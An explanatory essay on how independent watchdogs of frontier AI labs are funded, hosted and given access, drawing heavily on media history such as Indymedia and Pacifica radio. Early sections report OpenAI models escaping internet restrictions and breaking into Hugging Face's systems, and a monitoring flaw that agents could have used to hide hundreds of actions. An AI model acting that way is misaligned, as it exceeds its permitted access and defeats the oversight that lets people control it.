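# Independent monitors of AI developers: accountability, funding and dependence on platforms

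## What these bodies do and what they depend on

Monitoring bodies are organisations outside both government and the company they watch that gather evidence on the company's conduct and report it to the public. They include newspapers, campaign groups that publish scorecards and, more recently, specialist teams that test artificial intelligence (AI). Frontier AI labs, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, are hard to watch because they hold most of the evidence about their own conduct. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) explain in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that, as a result, the company that has the data, logs and model largely decides what outsiders assess, who assesses it, who pays and what the public sees.

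In the summer of 2026, during internal testing, OpenAI's models got around restrictions on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated. They planned for two days but stayed six, over three visits, and according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) adds that the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI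 pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Ordinary readers have no practical way to check that count.

AI labs have good reasons to keep some information secret. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that certain safety information would help malicious actors, and that some of it, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Because the labs will not publish everything, someone outside them has to get access to the evidence and report what it shows.

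### Reporting, scoring and testing

Reporting is journalism based on interviews, documents and leaks. Reuters, for example, disclosed that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Its reporters learned this from anonymous sources, and they also saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all its discussions with evaluators, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Reuters printed both replies and did not need either company's permission to publish.

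Scoring means grading a company's public material against a list of criteria or the company's own promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) does this for the documents in which developers set out how they will manage severe risks, giving a percentage and supporting quotations for each criterion. Anthropic's policy scored 90% for its commitment to share evaluation results with the public, government and the company's board. It scored 50% on replication by third parties, because it committed the company to releasing materials but did not require anyone to repeat the tests. Anyone with the document can redo the scoring, which is a strength of this method. But the scores measure only promises, so a lab could score 90% and then break the commitment, and a scorer working from the published text would not know.

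Testing and auditing need access to non-public information. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "evaluation" for measuring the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it, and "verification" for checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a claim about how much computing power a training run used. An audit, as they define it, does both, with deep and secure access to non-public information. A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or examines its safety practices. According to Brundage and colleagues, most assessments still rely on public information and publicly available products.

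Private access can reveal things that the other two activities almost certainly would not. METR and Redwood also ran a pilot review of OpenAI's internal monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the reviewers found a flaw that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors.

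### Accountability and independence

People tend to ask for accountability and independence in the same breath, yet a body can have either one without the other.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum must be a specific person or body, such as a superior, a court or a parliament. A watchdog that publishes its accounts and donor list online is transparent, but it is accountable only if such a forum can demand an explanation from it and impose consequences.

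A monitor is independent under pressure if it can publish a finding that a funder, a supplier or the monitored company dislikes, and still be operating afterwards. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates evaluators' freedom to judge and publish from their ability to run and repeat tests and keep operating over time. An evaluator may publish without interference while relying on precarious infrastructure.

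An evaluator that a lab hires by the year is highly accountable to the lab but has little independence, because the lab can ask its staff to explain their conclusions and can decline to renew the contract. A retired engineer who writes about AI labs, lives on a pension and hosts her website on a machine at home would be hard to silence, but it would also be hard to make her correct a mistake without taking her to court.

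### Five things a monitoring body needs

Every monitoring body needs money, hosting, distribution, access to what it observes, and legal protection. The useful questions about each are who can withdraw it, how fast, and whether a replacement exists.

A monitor can have years of notice before its **money** runs out and still be unable to replace it. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Meta put an initial $130 million, meant to cover six years, into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' content. The board depends wholly on Meta to refill the trust. A funder can also have influence without withdrawing anything. MediaJustice (2026), an American advocacy group, argues that newspapers in the 1960s were slow to report the dangers of smoking because cigarette makers were their largest advertisers, and that grants from technology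 companies now have the same effect. The parallel is plausible, but it does not establish that any particular newsroom has held back a story.

**Hosting** covers the servers a body publishes from and, if it tests models, the computers it runs the tests on. A commercial host can usually close an account at short notice, but a body with good backups can usually move. Donated computing credits are less secure. In a study of twelve African AI evaluation projects, Adan and colleagues counted a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, but a provider's credits as only partly so. They found that projects that controlled an evaluation's design but not its infrastructure were at most partly independent. This is weaker evidence than it first sounds, because the result follows partly from their test of independence, which already includes whether an evaluator could carry on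 without risk to its infrastructure.

**Distribution** is how the work reaches people, and a monitor can lose it suddenly. CJR's *The challenge of platform capture* (2023) describes how 5 Kanal, a Ukrainian television news channel, lost its Facebook page and more than half a million followers after it reported on abuses by the Russian army. The page later reopened, with a warning that the channel's accounts could face restrictions. Backups do not help much, because followers are tied to an account on someone else's network.

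The platforms that distribute a body's work are often a source of its income too. An essay in Tech Policy Press points out that in several countries where governments or their allies had captured the established media, independent outlets funded much of their work from advertising sold through platforms. Nechushtai, writing about Google and Facebook in *Could Digital Platforms Capture The Media Through Infrastructure?*, coined the term "infrastructural capture" for the extreme case, in which a body cannot keep operating without the services of the businesses it scrutinises. An AI watchdog that relies on a lab's own models for its analysis is moving toward that position.

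Monitors depend on the lab itself for access to its internal systems. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, concluded that whoever controls access can in effect veto any scrutiny. A lab can also grant only partial access. In November 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four outside assessors would work within the company. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages, and that staff from one of them, Apollo Research, had to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it had not pre-approved. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to talk to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.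 The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called the partners credible and the investigations valuable, but judged that the programme fell short of the "employee-level access" that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

**Legal cover** means whatever keeps a lawsuit or subpoena from ending the work: insurance, a lawyer, or a statute that shields good-faith research. An insurer can decline to renew a policy, and an evaluator can sign away some of its legal protection in a contract with the lab. Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to create safe harbours that protect good-faith safety research and auditing if the auditor follows established best practice. Anderljung and colleagues warn that fear of liability pushes evaluators toward checklists and away from the exploratory work that finds new problems.

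### A watchdog with three staff

Suppose three people set up a watchdog to follow one frontier lab. An editor looks after sources and investigations, a researcher tests the lab's public models, and an administrator does everything else. They spend $25,000 a month, of which one foundation gives $20,000 and readers give $5,000, and they have $75,000 in the bank. (The figures are invented.)

| What it relies on | Who can withdraw it | How fast | Replacement |
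|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation grant | The foundation | At the end of the grant year | Possibly, after months of applications |
| Rented cloud server | The cloud company | Hours or days | Yes, within days, if backups exist |
| Search, a social network and an email list | The companies that run them | Overnight | The email list can move; the followers cannot |
| Paid account for the lab's models; sources on its staff | The lab; the sources themselves | The same day | Little for the account; new sources take time |
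| Libel insurance | The insurer | Usually at renewal | Possibly, at a higher price after a claim |

Each row looks survivable on its own, but one event can affect several at once. Suppose the researcher's tests suggest that the lab has broken a published promise. The lab closes the account, citing its terms of use, and its lawyers send a letter. Answering the letter costs $40,000 that the insurance does not cover, which leaves $35,000. The foundation's trustees dislike litigation and let the grant lapse.

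The watchdog is now short by $20,000 a month. Its original reserve would have lasted almost four months, but the remaining money will last less than two, which is probably not long enough to win another grant. The server has stayed up throughout, and nobody has ordered the three to stop publishing.

A second funder would have helped them more than a second server. If two foundations had each given $10,000 a month and only one had left, the same $35,000 would have lasted three and a half months. Doing more than one kind of work also helps. Closing the account ends the model tests, but the editor can still call her sources and the team can score the lab's published promises.

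### Why media history belongs here, and where it stops helping

News organisations faced all five dependencies decades before anyone tested a language model. The most instructive examples are movement-run media and community media. In movement-run media, participants in a social movement, usually volunteers, run the outlet and set its editorial policy. The best-known example is Indymedia, the network of sites that grew out of the 1999 protests in Seattle. Community media are non-commercial outlets that the residents of a place or the members of a group control and produce for themselves.

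The experience of media outlets is useful because the record on AI is so short. METR carried out the first assessment from inside a frontier lab only in March 2026. Charnock and colleagues report that one METR employee spent three weeks probing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. Nobody knows how such an arrangement will work after ten years, or after a lab has lost patience with it. Media outlets have existed long enough to lose funders, hosts and owners, and sometimes they have recovered. When a financial group with ties to the government bought the Slovak daily *Sme* in 2014, around 50 journalists left and founded *Denník N*, an independent news site, according to Tech Policy Press.

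The comparison with the journalists who left *Sme* is weakest on consent. They took their skills and contacts with them and did not need the government's agreement to go on covering it. The METR and Redwood researchers in the summer pilot at OpenAI worked on company-issued devices that never left its premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report. CNA reported that the public got a broad summary, that OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from it, and that the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions, although the evaluators expected more openness in future.

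Monitors may have to negotiate with a developer even to describe the limits of their work, whereas a newspaper would not ask a company's permission to tell readers what it could not find out. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that an essential part of its arrangement with OpenAI is the company's agreement that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work.

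How far this undercuts the analogy depends on the activity. Reporters and scorers can work without the lab's permission, as a newsroom does, and a researcher with an ordinary account can learn something about a released model. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo was seeking to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. The point about timing still holds, because a test of the finished model comes too late to catch what earlier versions do inside the lab.

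### Five views

People who want stronger monitoring disagree about which of these dependencies to remove and which to accept. Some think a movement should run its own media on its own servers, so that no outside company can shut them down. Others give priority to ownership and want listeners, readers or members to control and fund the body. A third group favours watchdogs that stay outside the labs, rely on donations and publish without asking a lab's permission. Supporters of embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators examine a lab continuously with access comparable to that of its staff, think the evidence available inside is worth the dependence. Others want public authorities to license independent verification organisations to check AI systems or developers against set requirements. A compulsory fee on the companies would fund these organisations, and a separate administrator would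 choose which organisation examines which company.

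## The case for media run by a movement on its own servers

People who want movements to run their own media argue that whoever supplies the money and machines for publishing can take them back, so an editor can keep a promise of independence only as long as the people who pay and host her tolerate it. They conclude that the participants should own the servers, refuse money that comes with conditions, and make decisions together. Joint decisions matter because a group that leaves one person in charge of its servers depends on that person as it would on an outside owner.

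### How Indymedia worked

Indymedia, an activist network that published on its own servers, had centres on six continents. Todd Wolfson, who wrote a history of the network, says in Handel's *Medium and Movement* that the organisers of the November 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle did not trust CNN or Fox News to cover them fairly. The organisers opened an independent media centre in an abandoned shopfront, and about a hundred volunteers went out to film. Activists elsewhere copied the model. *Becoming Global (Un)Civil Society* (Sullivan, Spicer and Böhm, 2011) puts the number of centres at 30 in 2000, 104 in 2002 and more than 160 by the time it was written.

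Each centre's website carried a newswire, a running list of reports that anyone could add to. Someone who had just watched the police break up a march could type up what she had seen, attach photographs or sound, and post it under a pseudonym. Her report went onto the newswire without an editor approving it first. She could also use a computer at the centre itself, which during big protests worked something like an alternative internet café, according to the web journal transversal. Volunteers in the local collective moderated the newswire and chose which stories to feature prominently.

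The collective therefore could not stop a report from appearing, but it had considerable influence over whether anyone noticed it. Giraud notes in *Has radical participatory online media really 'failed'?* (2014) that critics complained the choice of features reflected a particular worldview.

Indymedia made decisions by consensus rather than by vote. People discussed a proposal until they reached an agreement that nobody blocked. They did this by email for the whole network and at open meetings for a single centre. The network also admitted new centres by consensus. A group wrote an application explaining how it would uphold the network's principles, such as staying non-profit, and found an existing member to act as its liaison. An international working group then discussed the application on a mailing list. If any member of the working group blocked it, the applicants had to revise it and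 try again.

Activists in Cairo faced long delays when they applied to join Indymedia in 2011. A member of the working group blocked their application because their home page did not list Indymedia's Israeli centre. The Israeli centre supported Cairo because it understood censorship in the region, and that settled the objection, but then nobody volunteered as liaison. In April the Cairo group wrote that they would probably occupy Tahrir Square again the next day, and that they "would have liked to have Indymedia up and running". Rules meant to keep the network democratic had excluded activists who already agreed to its principles and were in the middle of a revolution.

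### The Ford Foundation's money

The network's most famous block concerned the Ford Foundation, one of the largest grant-makers in the United States. According to Corporate Watch's *Indymedia refuses to be co-opted by the Knight Foundation* (2008), the foundation proposed in September 2002 to pay for a regional Indymedia meeting, and the network turned the money down after many volunteers, particularly in Argentina, objected. (Sullivan and colleagues date the discussion to 2001 and Giraud dates it to 2004. Corporate Watch, a British research group, is the only one of them to give a month, so 2002 is probably right.)

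The accounts also differ on what Ford was accused of. Corporate Watch mentions alleged links to the CIA. Giraud mentions past support for the Pinochet regime in Chile, while Wolfson (2013), in *Democracy or autonomy?*, points to the foundation's history in Argentina's "dirty war", in which the military government killed thousands of its opponents. The Argentine volunteers feared that the local organisations they worked with would stop trusting them, even if Ford asked for nothing in return.

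Klein writes in *Evicting Indymedia Argentina* that during the uprising of December 2001, when Argentina went through four presidents in two weeks, the group's site became the only way for tens of thousands of visitors from abroad to follow events. Klein admired the centre, but it clearly depended on access to people in the streets, and it could have lost that access because of a grant to somebody else.

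This is the best argument for a shared veto. Most centres were in North America and Europe, so a majority vote could easily have accepted the money and left the Argentines to bear the damage. Letting each centre decide for itself which money to take would not have protected them either, because all the centres used the same name. But the veto also hurt volunteers elsewhere, who lost the money for their meeting over a problem they did not have, and Wolfson writes that the quarrel almost shut the network down.

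The use of the veto in 2008 looks less impressive. A few volunteers, mainly from Boston, applied to the Knight Foundation, an American funder of journalism, for $200,000 to adapt Drupal, a free program for running websites. They listed 13 centres as participants, some of which had never seen the proposal. The centre in Rosario, Argentina, blocked it, and centres in the Netherlands and London joined the block. These centres had good reason to complain that nobody had asked them. Other volunteers objected to paying a few technicians when everyone else worked for nothing, including people who had "bled in the streets" for the network.

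But Corporate Watch also reports a complaint that Drupal could not cope with heavy traffic, or provide the decentralisation that helps a site survive when the police confiscate its server. The grant would have paid for work on Drupal, so by protecting itself from a funder, the network may have left itself more exposed to the police. It also still had no agreed procedure for raising money on behalf of the whole network. A finance working group had drafted one in February 2003 that would have required fundraisers to give notice and leave time for comment, but the network never formally adopted it.

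Poorer groups find it harder to refuse money. In 2004 the organisers of an African Indymedia conference in Senegal asked the global network to pay for delegates' plane tickets. Uruguay's centre blocked the request, arguing that such payments would create "dependent" media. The African centres ended up using money from non-governmental organisations, and a later meeting in Mali took place in government buildings, according to Giraud. The refusal was meant to prevent dependence within the network, but it probably made the network's poorest members more dependent on outsiders.

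### Owning the machines

Giraud describes Indymedia as a network that used its own servers, which kept users' data away from commercial companies. But not every centre did this, and in 2004 the FBI took hard drives from a company that hosted several of them. Most small groups can't run a server, and a few movement organisations do it for them.

Riseup provides email, mailing lists, chat and other services to activists. According to the anarchist site It's Going Down, it started in Seattle in 1999 on borrowed equipment. Volunteers run it as an autonomous collective, and Riseup says it relies on donations from its users. The sums can be small, and Vice reported on a campaign by outside supporters to raise $10,000 for a new server, other hardware and software. Labour is harder to replace, and in a newsletter appealing for donations, Riseup (2023) warned that without a lot of mostly invisible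 maintenance its services would "bit-rot, and eventually fail".

May First, a cooperative of movement organisations and activists in the United States and Mexico, gives its users more control. It reports 850 members, who host over 2,000 websites and 10,000 email addresses on hardware they own collectively. The Mexico Solidarity Project puts membership at around 650 and adds that only a few members are media organisations. In the interview *Alfredo Lopez on May First Movement Technology*, the cooperative's co-founder says that members own more than 120 servers. Members elect the governing body and rank the year's priorities at an annual meeting. According to May First's *Member Benefits*, dues pay for the whole infrastructure.

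A Riseup user who dislikes a decision can stop donating or leave, but would struggle to hold a particular person responsible, since Riseup's *About Us* introduces the collective's members under bird names, such as Pigeon and Rook. This presumably protects them from the authorities as well as from their users. A May First member can vote against the people in charge, which is closer to what Bovens means by accountability. May First also fits the original argument better, because the people who depend on the servers own them. It still runs on very little labour, and lists three workers, one of them unpaid, alongside teams of members.

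Ownership by a movement does not guarantee that the administrators will behave well. In 2010 it emerged that a server used by Indymedia's British site had been storing users' IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. Giraud reports that the group running the site defended this as protection against government attacks. But police looking for an anonymous source would want those stored addresses.

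Movement hosting would have done little for the three-person watchdog described earlier, which lost its grant and its account with the lab while its server kept running. It would be more useful to an outlet that published leaked documents from a lab. May First's *Autonomous Infrastructure for Social Movements* promises that the cooperative will fight for members who face threats, which is more than most commercial hosts offer. But the cooperative has only two paid workers and a volunteer, which limits how many members it can defend at once.

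### Mídia Ninja's opposite bet

Mídia Ninja, a left-wing Brazilian network of activist journalists, built its audience on commercial social networks. It grew out of Fora do Eixo, a circuit of cultural producers, and launched in March 2013. That June and July it live-streamed mass protests across Brazil and gained hundreds of thousands of followers. It reached these people on sites they already used, whereas an Indymedia centre would have had to persuade them to visit an unfamiliar website.

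But the platforms control the connection to those followers, as the Ukrainian channel 5 Kanal found when it lost its Facebook page. Mídia Ninja now also has a news portal, where it could keep publishing if it lost an account.

Mídia Ninja used other people's platforms but still faced the kind of arguments about money and control that had troubled Indymedia. In 2013 former members and artists accused Fora do Eixo of withholding fees and exploiting people's work, and one of its founders publicly defended himself. In March 2025 the newspaper *Estadão* reported that two organisations linked to Mídia Ninja had obtained R$4 million through federal agreements, parliamentary amendments and incentive laws, although the group says it does not live on public funds. Whether or not these claims are true, they concern who funds the group and who controls it, which a large following does not settle.

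### Why most centres stopped publishing

The main objection to this approach is that most of Indymedia is gone. Giraud's regional figures add up to 142 active centres in 2004, 175 in 2010 and 68 in 2014, though another of her counts implies only 51 for 2014. By then, Africa, Canada and most of Asia had none left. The collapse may have started before 2010, because some centres the network listed as active that year had posted nothing since the mid-2000s.

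Volunteers ran out of time. Centres in Baltimore, Pittsburgh and Buffalo switched off publishing because they lacked people and resources. Those in London and Hungary lost editors as the wider movement against corporate globalisation faded. A volunteer collective draws its staff from the movement it covers, so it loses them when the movement weakens, while a newsroom that pays salaries can outlast a lull in public interest.

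Open publishing added to the work. Chicago disabled it because of spam. In Vancouver, anonymous posting let in spam and trolls, and the collective was so reluctant to exclude anybody that it failed to deal with sexism among its members, and women then left. Corporate Watch's article about the Knight grant, posted on the British site, attracted 39 comments. The early comments' titles are mostly about foundation money, but many of the later ones are insults, and one accuses a commenter of being a police informer.

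Informal leaders are a subtler problem. Jo Freeman argued in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, an essay from the early 1970s, that groups without formal leaders acquire informal ones, who are harder to challenge because nobody has the authority to do so. Long email discussions made this worse at Indymedia, where some people's opinions came to carry undue weight. Members who wanted to know why a decision was made often had no particular person to question or remove.

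The audience then moved to commercial platforms. When the Occupy protests reached San Diego in 2011, the local Indymedia crew covered them and offered support, but the occupiers chose Facebook, Twitter and Livestream. These platforms were easier to use, especially on phones, and volunteers could not keep up with companies that employed thousands of engineers.

Defenders of the model have answers to some of these criticisms. On abuse, the scholar Scott Uzelman, who studied the Vancouver centre, argued that it had confused a resource open to everybody with one that its users govern together. A shared resource needs rules and the power to exclude people who wreck it, so he blamed the way the collective used its freedom. This seems right, but it gives up part of the original promise, since somebody has to apply the rules. In Britain, a small group of activists who were hard to challenge ended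 up deciding the rules.

The San Diego volunteer pointed out that very little of what Occupy posted on commercial platforms was still easy to find two years later. Turkish police arrested people for their posts on Twitter during the Gezi Park protests of 2013, while Istanbul's Indymedia centre went on publishing footage. This is a fair argument for the anonymity that movement-run servers can offer, but a government can still cut off their readers. Turkey had blocked the Istanbul site in 2008, Greece blocked Indymedia in 2013, and Germany banned the local site linksunten.indymedia in 2017.

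Giraud argues more broadly that Indymedia's decline was not a failure, because later movements adopted its practices, such as live coverage and media tents at protest camps. That may be true of protest, but it is much less reassuring for anyone monitoring an institution, because a monitor has to keep its records and last long enough to check whether the institution kept the promises it made five years ago.

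The centres that lasted are better evidence for the model. In 2014 Argentina's central site was the only one in the network with more than 20 posts a day, and it was full of news from unions, squatters and other local groups. These were the sort of organisations whose trust the Argentine volunteers had feared losing over the Ford grant. Turning down the grant doesn't fully explain the site's success, since Argentina also had unusually active movements, but the volunteers seem to have been right that their work depended on that trust.

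Volunteers have run Indybay, the San Francisco Bay Area centre, since 2000. One of its first projects was a page exposing bad landlords, and it soon added coverage of local labour disputes and police brutality. In 2006 the nearby Santa Cruz centre moved onto Indybay's site, where the Santa Cruz collective kept control of its own page.

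## The case for ownership by listeners, readers or members

Indymedia could refuse a grant because its volunteers were unpaid, but when the wider movement faded it had no money to keep anyone working. Member ownership is meant to solve this by raising a small amount from each of thousands of people. The money pays for staff, and each contributor gets a vote on who runs the organisation.

Small payments from many people make it hard for any one payer to threaten the organisation. Congress took back money it had promised to American public broadcasters in 2025 by passing one bill, whereas thousands of donors would each have to decide to stop giving. Members' votes guard against leaders who stop serving their audience. Members who can question and replace the leaders are a forum in Bovens's sense.

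The invented watchdog with three staff spends $25,000 a month and gets $20,000 of it from one foundation. If 2,500 members covered the budget instead, at $10 a month each, an angry member could take away only $10. If 2% of members left each month for unrelated reasons, such as losing a job, the watchdog would lose about 50 members a month and almost never more than 75, so it could plan for the loss.

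This calculation fails if many members leave at once. A report that drove away a third of them would cost the watchdog over $8,000 a month. That is still much less than the foundation's grant, but it shows that membership protects a watchdog better against pressure from a lab than against pressure from its own supporters.

### Pacifica's listeners pay, then win a vote

Pacifica, an American network of five noncommercial radio stations, has tried this for longer than almost anyone. Two pacifists, Lewis Hill and E. John Lewis, founded it in 1946, and its first station, KPFA in Berkeley, went on air in April 1949. They wanted radio that relied on neither advertisers nor universities, so they asked listeners to pay, an arrangement that became known as listener sponsorship. The payments were voluntary, since anyone with a radio could listen for free. By 1977 Pacifica also had stations in Los Angeles,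 New York, Houston and Washington.

In 1973 WBAI in New York broadcast the comedian George Carlin's "Filthy Words" routine uncensored. A listener complained, and the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting, reprimanded WBAI's owner, Pacifica. Pacifica challenged the reprimand and won in an appeals court, but the commission appealed to the Supreme Court, which ruled against Pacifica five to four. A station that depended on advertising would probably not have fought the case that far over a comedy routine.

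The listeners who paid for Pacifica did not elect its board. During the 1990s many came to suspect that the national board wanted to centralise programming, bring in money from corporate foundations, and perhaps sell KPFA or WBAI, whose frequencies were very valuable. In 1999 the board fired several people at KPFA, including its general manager, Nicole Sawaya. Strikes, demonstrations and lawsuits followed. Without a vote, listeners had no good way to remove the board. They could have stopped donating, but that would have taken money from the station they were trying to save.

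A legal settlement in late 2001 brought in an interim board to write new bylaws. After two years of argument among thousands of listeners and activists, listeners and staff at each station gained the right to elect a local board, and the local boards chose most of the national directors. Listeners qualified to vote by giving $25 or volunteering for three hours during the year, according to *Pacifica Bylaws Referendum 2020*, Peñaloza's (2020) report as the network's election supervisor.

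### Elections did not keep Pacifica out of debt

The elected leadership hired Sawaya as executive director in 2007. She left after two weeks, came back the following March, and resigned that September, citing "dysfunctional" governance and "shoddy and opaque" business practices. In August 2013 WBAI laid off about two-thirds of its staff, reportedly including the whole news department.

The Pacifica Foundation had no large donor and relied on listeners' money, as supporters of member ownership recommend, but in 2014 it was still heading for serious trouble. Its accounts for the year to September 2014 show $10.3 million from listeners and only about $216,000 in grants. The network owed $3.1 million more than it owned, up from $2.3 million a year earlier.

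Much of the trouble came from one creditor, a landlord, who could endanger the network in a way that no single listener could. In 2005 WBAI signed a 15-year lease for its antenna on the Empire State Building, with rent that rose by 9% a year. The rent reached more than half a million dollars a year, which Pacifica claimed was about four times the market price. In October 2017 the landlord won $1.8 million in a ruling that put a claim on the assets of all five stations. Pacifica settled the following April.

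In October 2019 John Vernile, then Pacifica's executive director, abruptly shut down WBAI's local operations and replaced its programmes with material from other stations and outside sources. A New York court ruled in November that he had acted without proper authority and ordered the station to reopen. The limits on his power protected local programming, but it took a lawsuit to enforce them.

### Who turns up to vote

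In January 2020 a court ordered a referendum on replacing Pacifica's bylaws, after more than 1% of members signed a petition. Peñaloza reports that 23% of the 42,491 eligible listeners voted, the highest turnout in any Pacifica election. Two-thirds of them rejected the proposal, so 6,340 people, about 15% of those eligible, decided how the network would govern itself.

When turnout is low, a well-organised faction might win. The 2020 figures only partly support this concern. At WBAI, 95% of listeners who voted opposed the change, while Houston's listeners narrowly favoured it. But even without WBAI, the listeners who voted would have rejected it by about three to two.

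The result of the separate staff vote was less secure. WBAI had 22% of the eligible staff and cast 30% of the staff votes, again almost all against. Without WBAI's votes, opponents would have led by only about 185 to 170. The definition of staff therefore mattered a great deal, particularly because unpaid workers could qualify.

In 2021 a group called New Day Pacifica proposed another set of bylaws, and Pacifica sued to stop them taking effect. The group's own account, in Columbus Free Press' *Pacifica Finally Settles Its Long, Strange Legal Trip*, says 55% of the members who voted supported the bylaws. It also says the dispute was partly about whether staff had to approve the change separately, and that WBAI had no records showing that its unpaid staff had worked the required 30 hours in three months. The two sides settled before a judge decided whether the unpaid staff's votes should count.

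The national board accepted the settlement in April 2025 to avoid further costs, according to the motion in Hewitt (2025), *Bylaws Action taken at the April 3, 2025 PNB meeting*. The new bylaws cut the national board from 22 members to 15. Members now elect eleven of the fifteen directly, and local boards concentrate on fundraising, outreach and publicity, according to the Pacifica Foundation's *Pacifica National Board & Local Station Board Elections*. The Pacifica Foundation (2025) said it had reduced its debt by 58% and fully repaid a $2.1 million loan. Pacifica eventually repaired some of the damage, but its members waited nearly four years for changes that, by New Day's count, most voters had already approved.

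Running the elections was hard too. The 2018 election went through three supervisors and ran into the following year. The first resigned and the second went missing, according to Penaloza's *Pacifica Election Final Report 2018* (2019). In 2024 the Washington station had only as many candidates as vacancies, so they took their seats without a vote, according to the Pacifica Foundation's *FINAL RESULTS* (2024). In Berkeley's contested election, a slate calling itself KPFA Protectors claims to have won eight of the twelve seats. A slate with a mailing list has a large advantage when most people don't vote, though members may simply have liked its candidates, and slates help voters who don't know the individual candidates.

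The first election under the new bylaws began on 15 August 2026. By the end of the month, about a third of the way through voting, turnout among listeners was 8%, according to the Pacifica Foundation (2026). The election needed 10% to be valid, and turnout may well have passed that mark in September. But that threshold is low enough that just over 5% of the members could choose the winner of a two-way race.

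Change-Links' *Litigation Initiated Against Unfair Pacifica Election Process* accuses the election supervisor of disqualifying opposition candidates on flimsy grounds while ignoring violations by the New Day faction. It says one candidate lost her place on the ballot because she failed to stop someone else from criticising Pacifica's programmes at a protest. A judge refused to block certification of the results, but the underlying challenge was still pending. This is a partisan account from the losing side, and the supervisor may have had better reasons than it gives. Still, a member reading it would struggle to tell whether the election was fair, which weakens the election as a way of holding leaders to account.

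An AI watchdog with the same rules would also risk someone buying enough memberships to control its votes. If it had 40,000 members and 4,000 of them voted, 4,001 new memberships at $25 each would be enough to outvote them. That would cost about $100,000, a trivial sum for a frontier lab. The buyer would need thousands of real people to lend their names, which would be hard to keep secret. Even so, a watchdog would be wise to make new members wait a year before voting and to keep better membership records than WBAI apparently did.

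### What members decide and what editors keep

Cooperatives can limit the damage from such fights by restricting what members vote on. Die Tageszeitung, a left-wing Berlin daily known as taz, began in 1978 and is now a cooperative. Readers buy shares for €500 each, and each member has one vote, however many shares they own. The members elect a supervisory board, but employees largely run the paper and the editors decide what goes into it. The members' support also lets taz have a website without a paywall.

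The Bristol Cable, a local news cooperative in the west of England, let people join for £1 a month when it started in 2014. Members elect directors and vote on broad priorities for coverage, while journalists choose and edit the stories. This division seems sensible for a monitoring body. Members could decide that a watchdog should spend the year on AI companies' treatment of whistleblowers, for example, but they should not vote on whether a particular lab broke a promise.

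A Cable member who dislikes an article can cancel next month's payment, while a taz shareholder has already handed over his capital and cannot punish the paper that way. But taz can spend each €500 only once, and it still has to sell subscriptions.

Ownership by readers can also be mostly nominal. In 1945 supporters of the *Daily Worker*, a British communist newspaper, set up a readers' cooperative and sold £1 shares. The Communist Party transferred ownership of the paper to the cooperative the following January but kept editorial and political control. Anyone assessing a member-owned watchdog should find out whether the members can actually dismiss the people in charge.

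Readers can also fund a paper without owning it. Indymedia activists in New York launched *The Indypendent* in 2000 to bring the network's journalism to people offline. It now prints 30,000 free copies a month and gets most of its money from reader donations. It has outlasted most Indymedia centres, which suggests that regular income from readers helped. But a company, The Indypendent, Inc., owns the paper, and donors do not receive shares. This arrangement may work well while readers and editors agree, but the KPFA dispute shows that donors lack the power of owners when they disagree with those running the outlet.

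### Who can afford to join, and how many are needed

People who can spare €500 for a share in a newspaper, or who donate to one, are probably richer than average. A member-owned AI watchdog would probably attract professionals such as engineers and academics. It might hear much less from the contractors who label training data, or from people who lost benefits because of an automated decision. Making the reporting free helps poorer readers but does not let them vote.

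Pacifica lets people become members by volunteering for three hours instead of donating $25. This is a good but partial way to include people who can't afford the donation. It still favours people with free time, and somebody has to record the hours. A watchdog could also reserve board seats for people affected by AI systems, though this would lead to more arguments about who qualifies.

Slow growth is probably a bigger obstacle. The watchdog with three staff spends $300,000 a year, so it would need 12,000 members paying $25 a year. Pacifica had more than three times as many members in 2020, but it had been broadcasting for seventy years and could ask for money on the radio in five large cities. A new watchdog would most likely need a foundation to pay its staff while it recruited members, so it would depend on that foundation during the years when it was easiest to shut down. Charging $10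 a month would cut the number of members needed to 2,500, but would make the membership less representative of the public.

### Buying the product like any other customer

Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that has tested products since 1936, shows that members' money can pay for technical work as well as journalism. Its shoppers buy cars, appliances and other goods anonymously from ordinary shops and dealers, which prevents manufacturers from sending specially prepared samples. It also refuses advertising, so a carmaker cannot respond to a bad review by cancelling its adverts.

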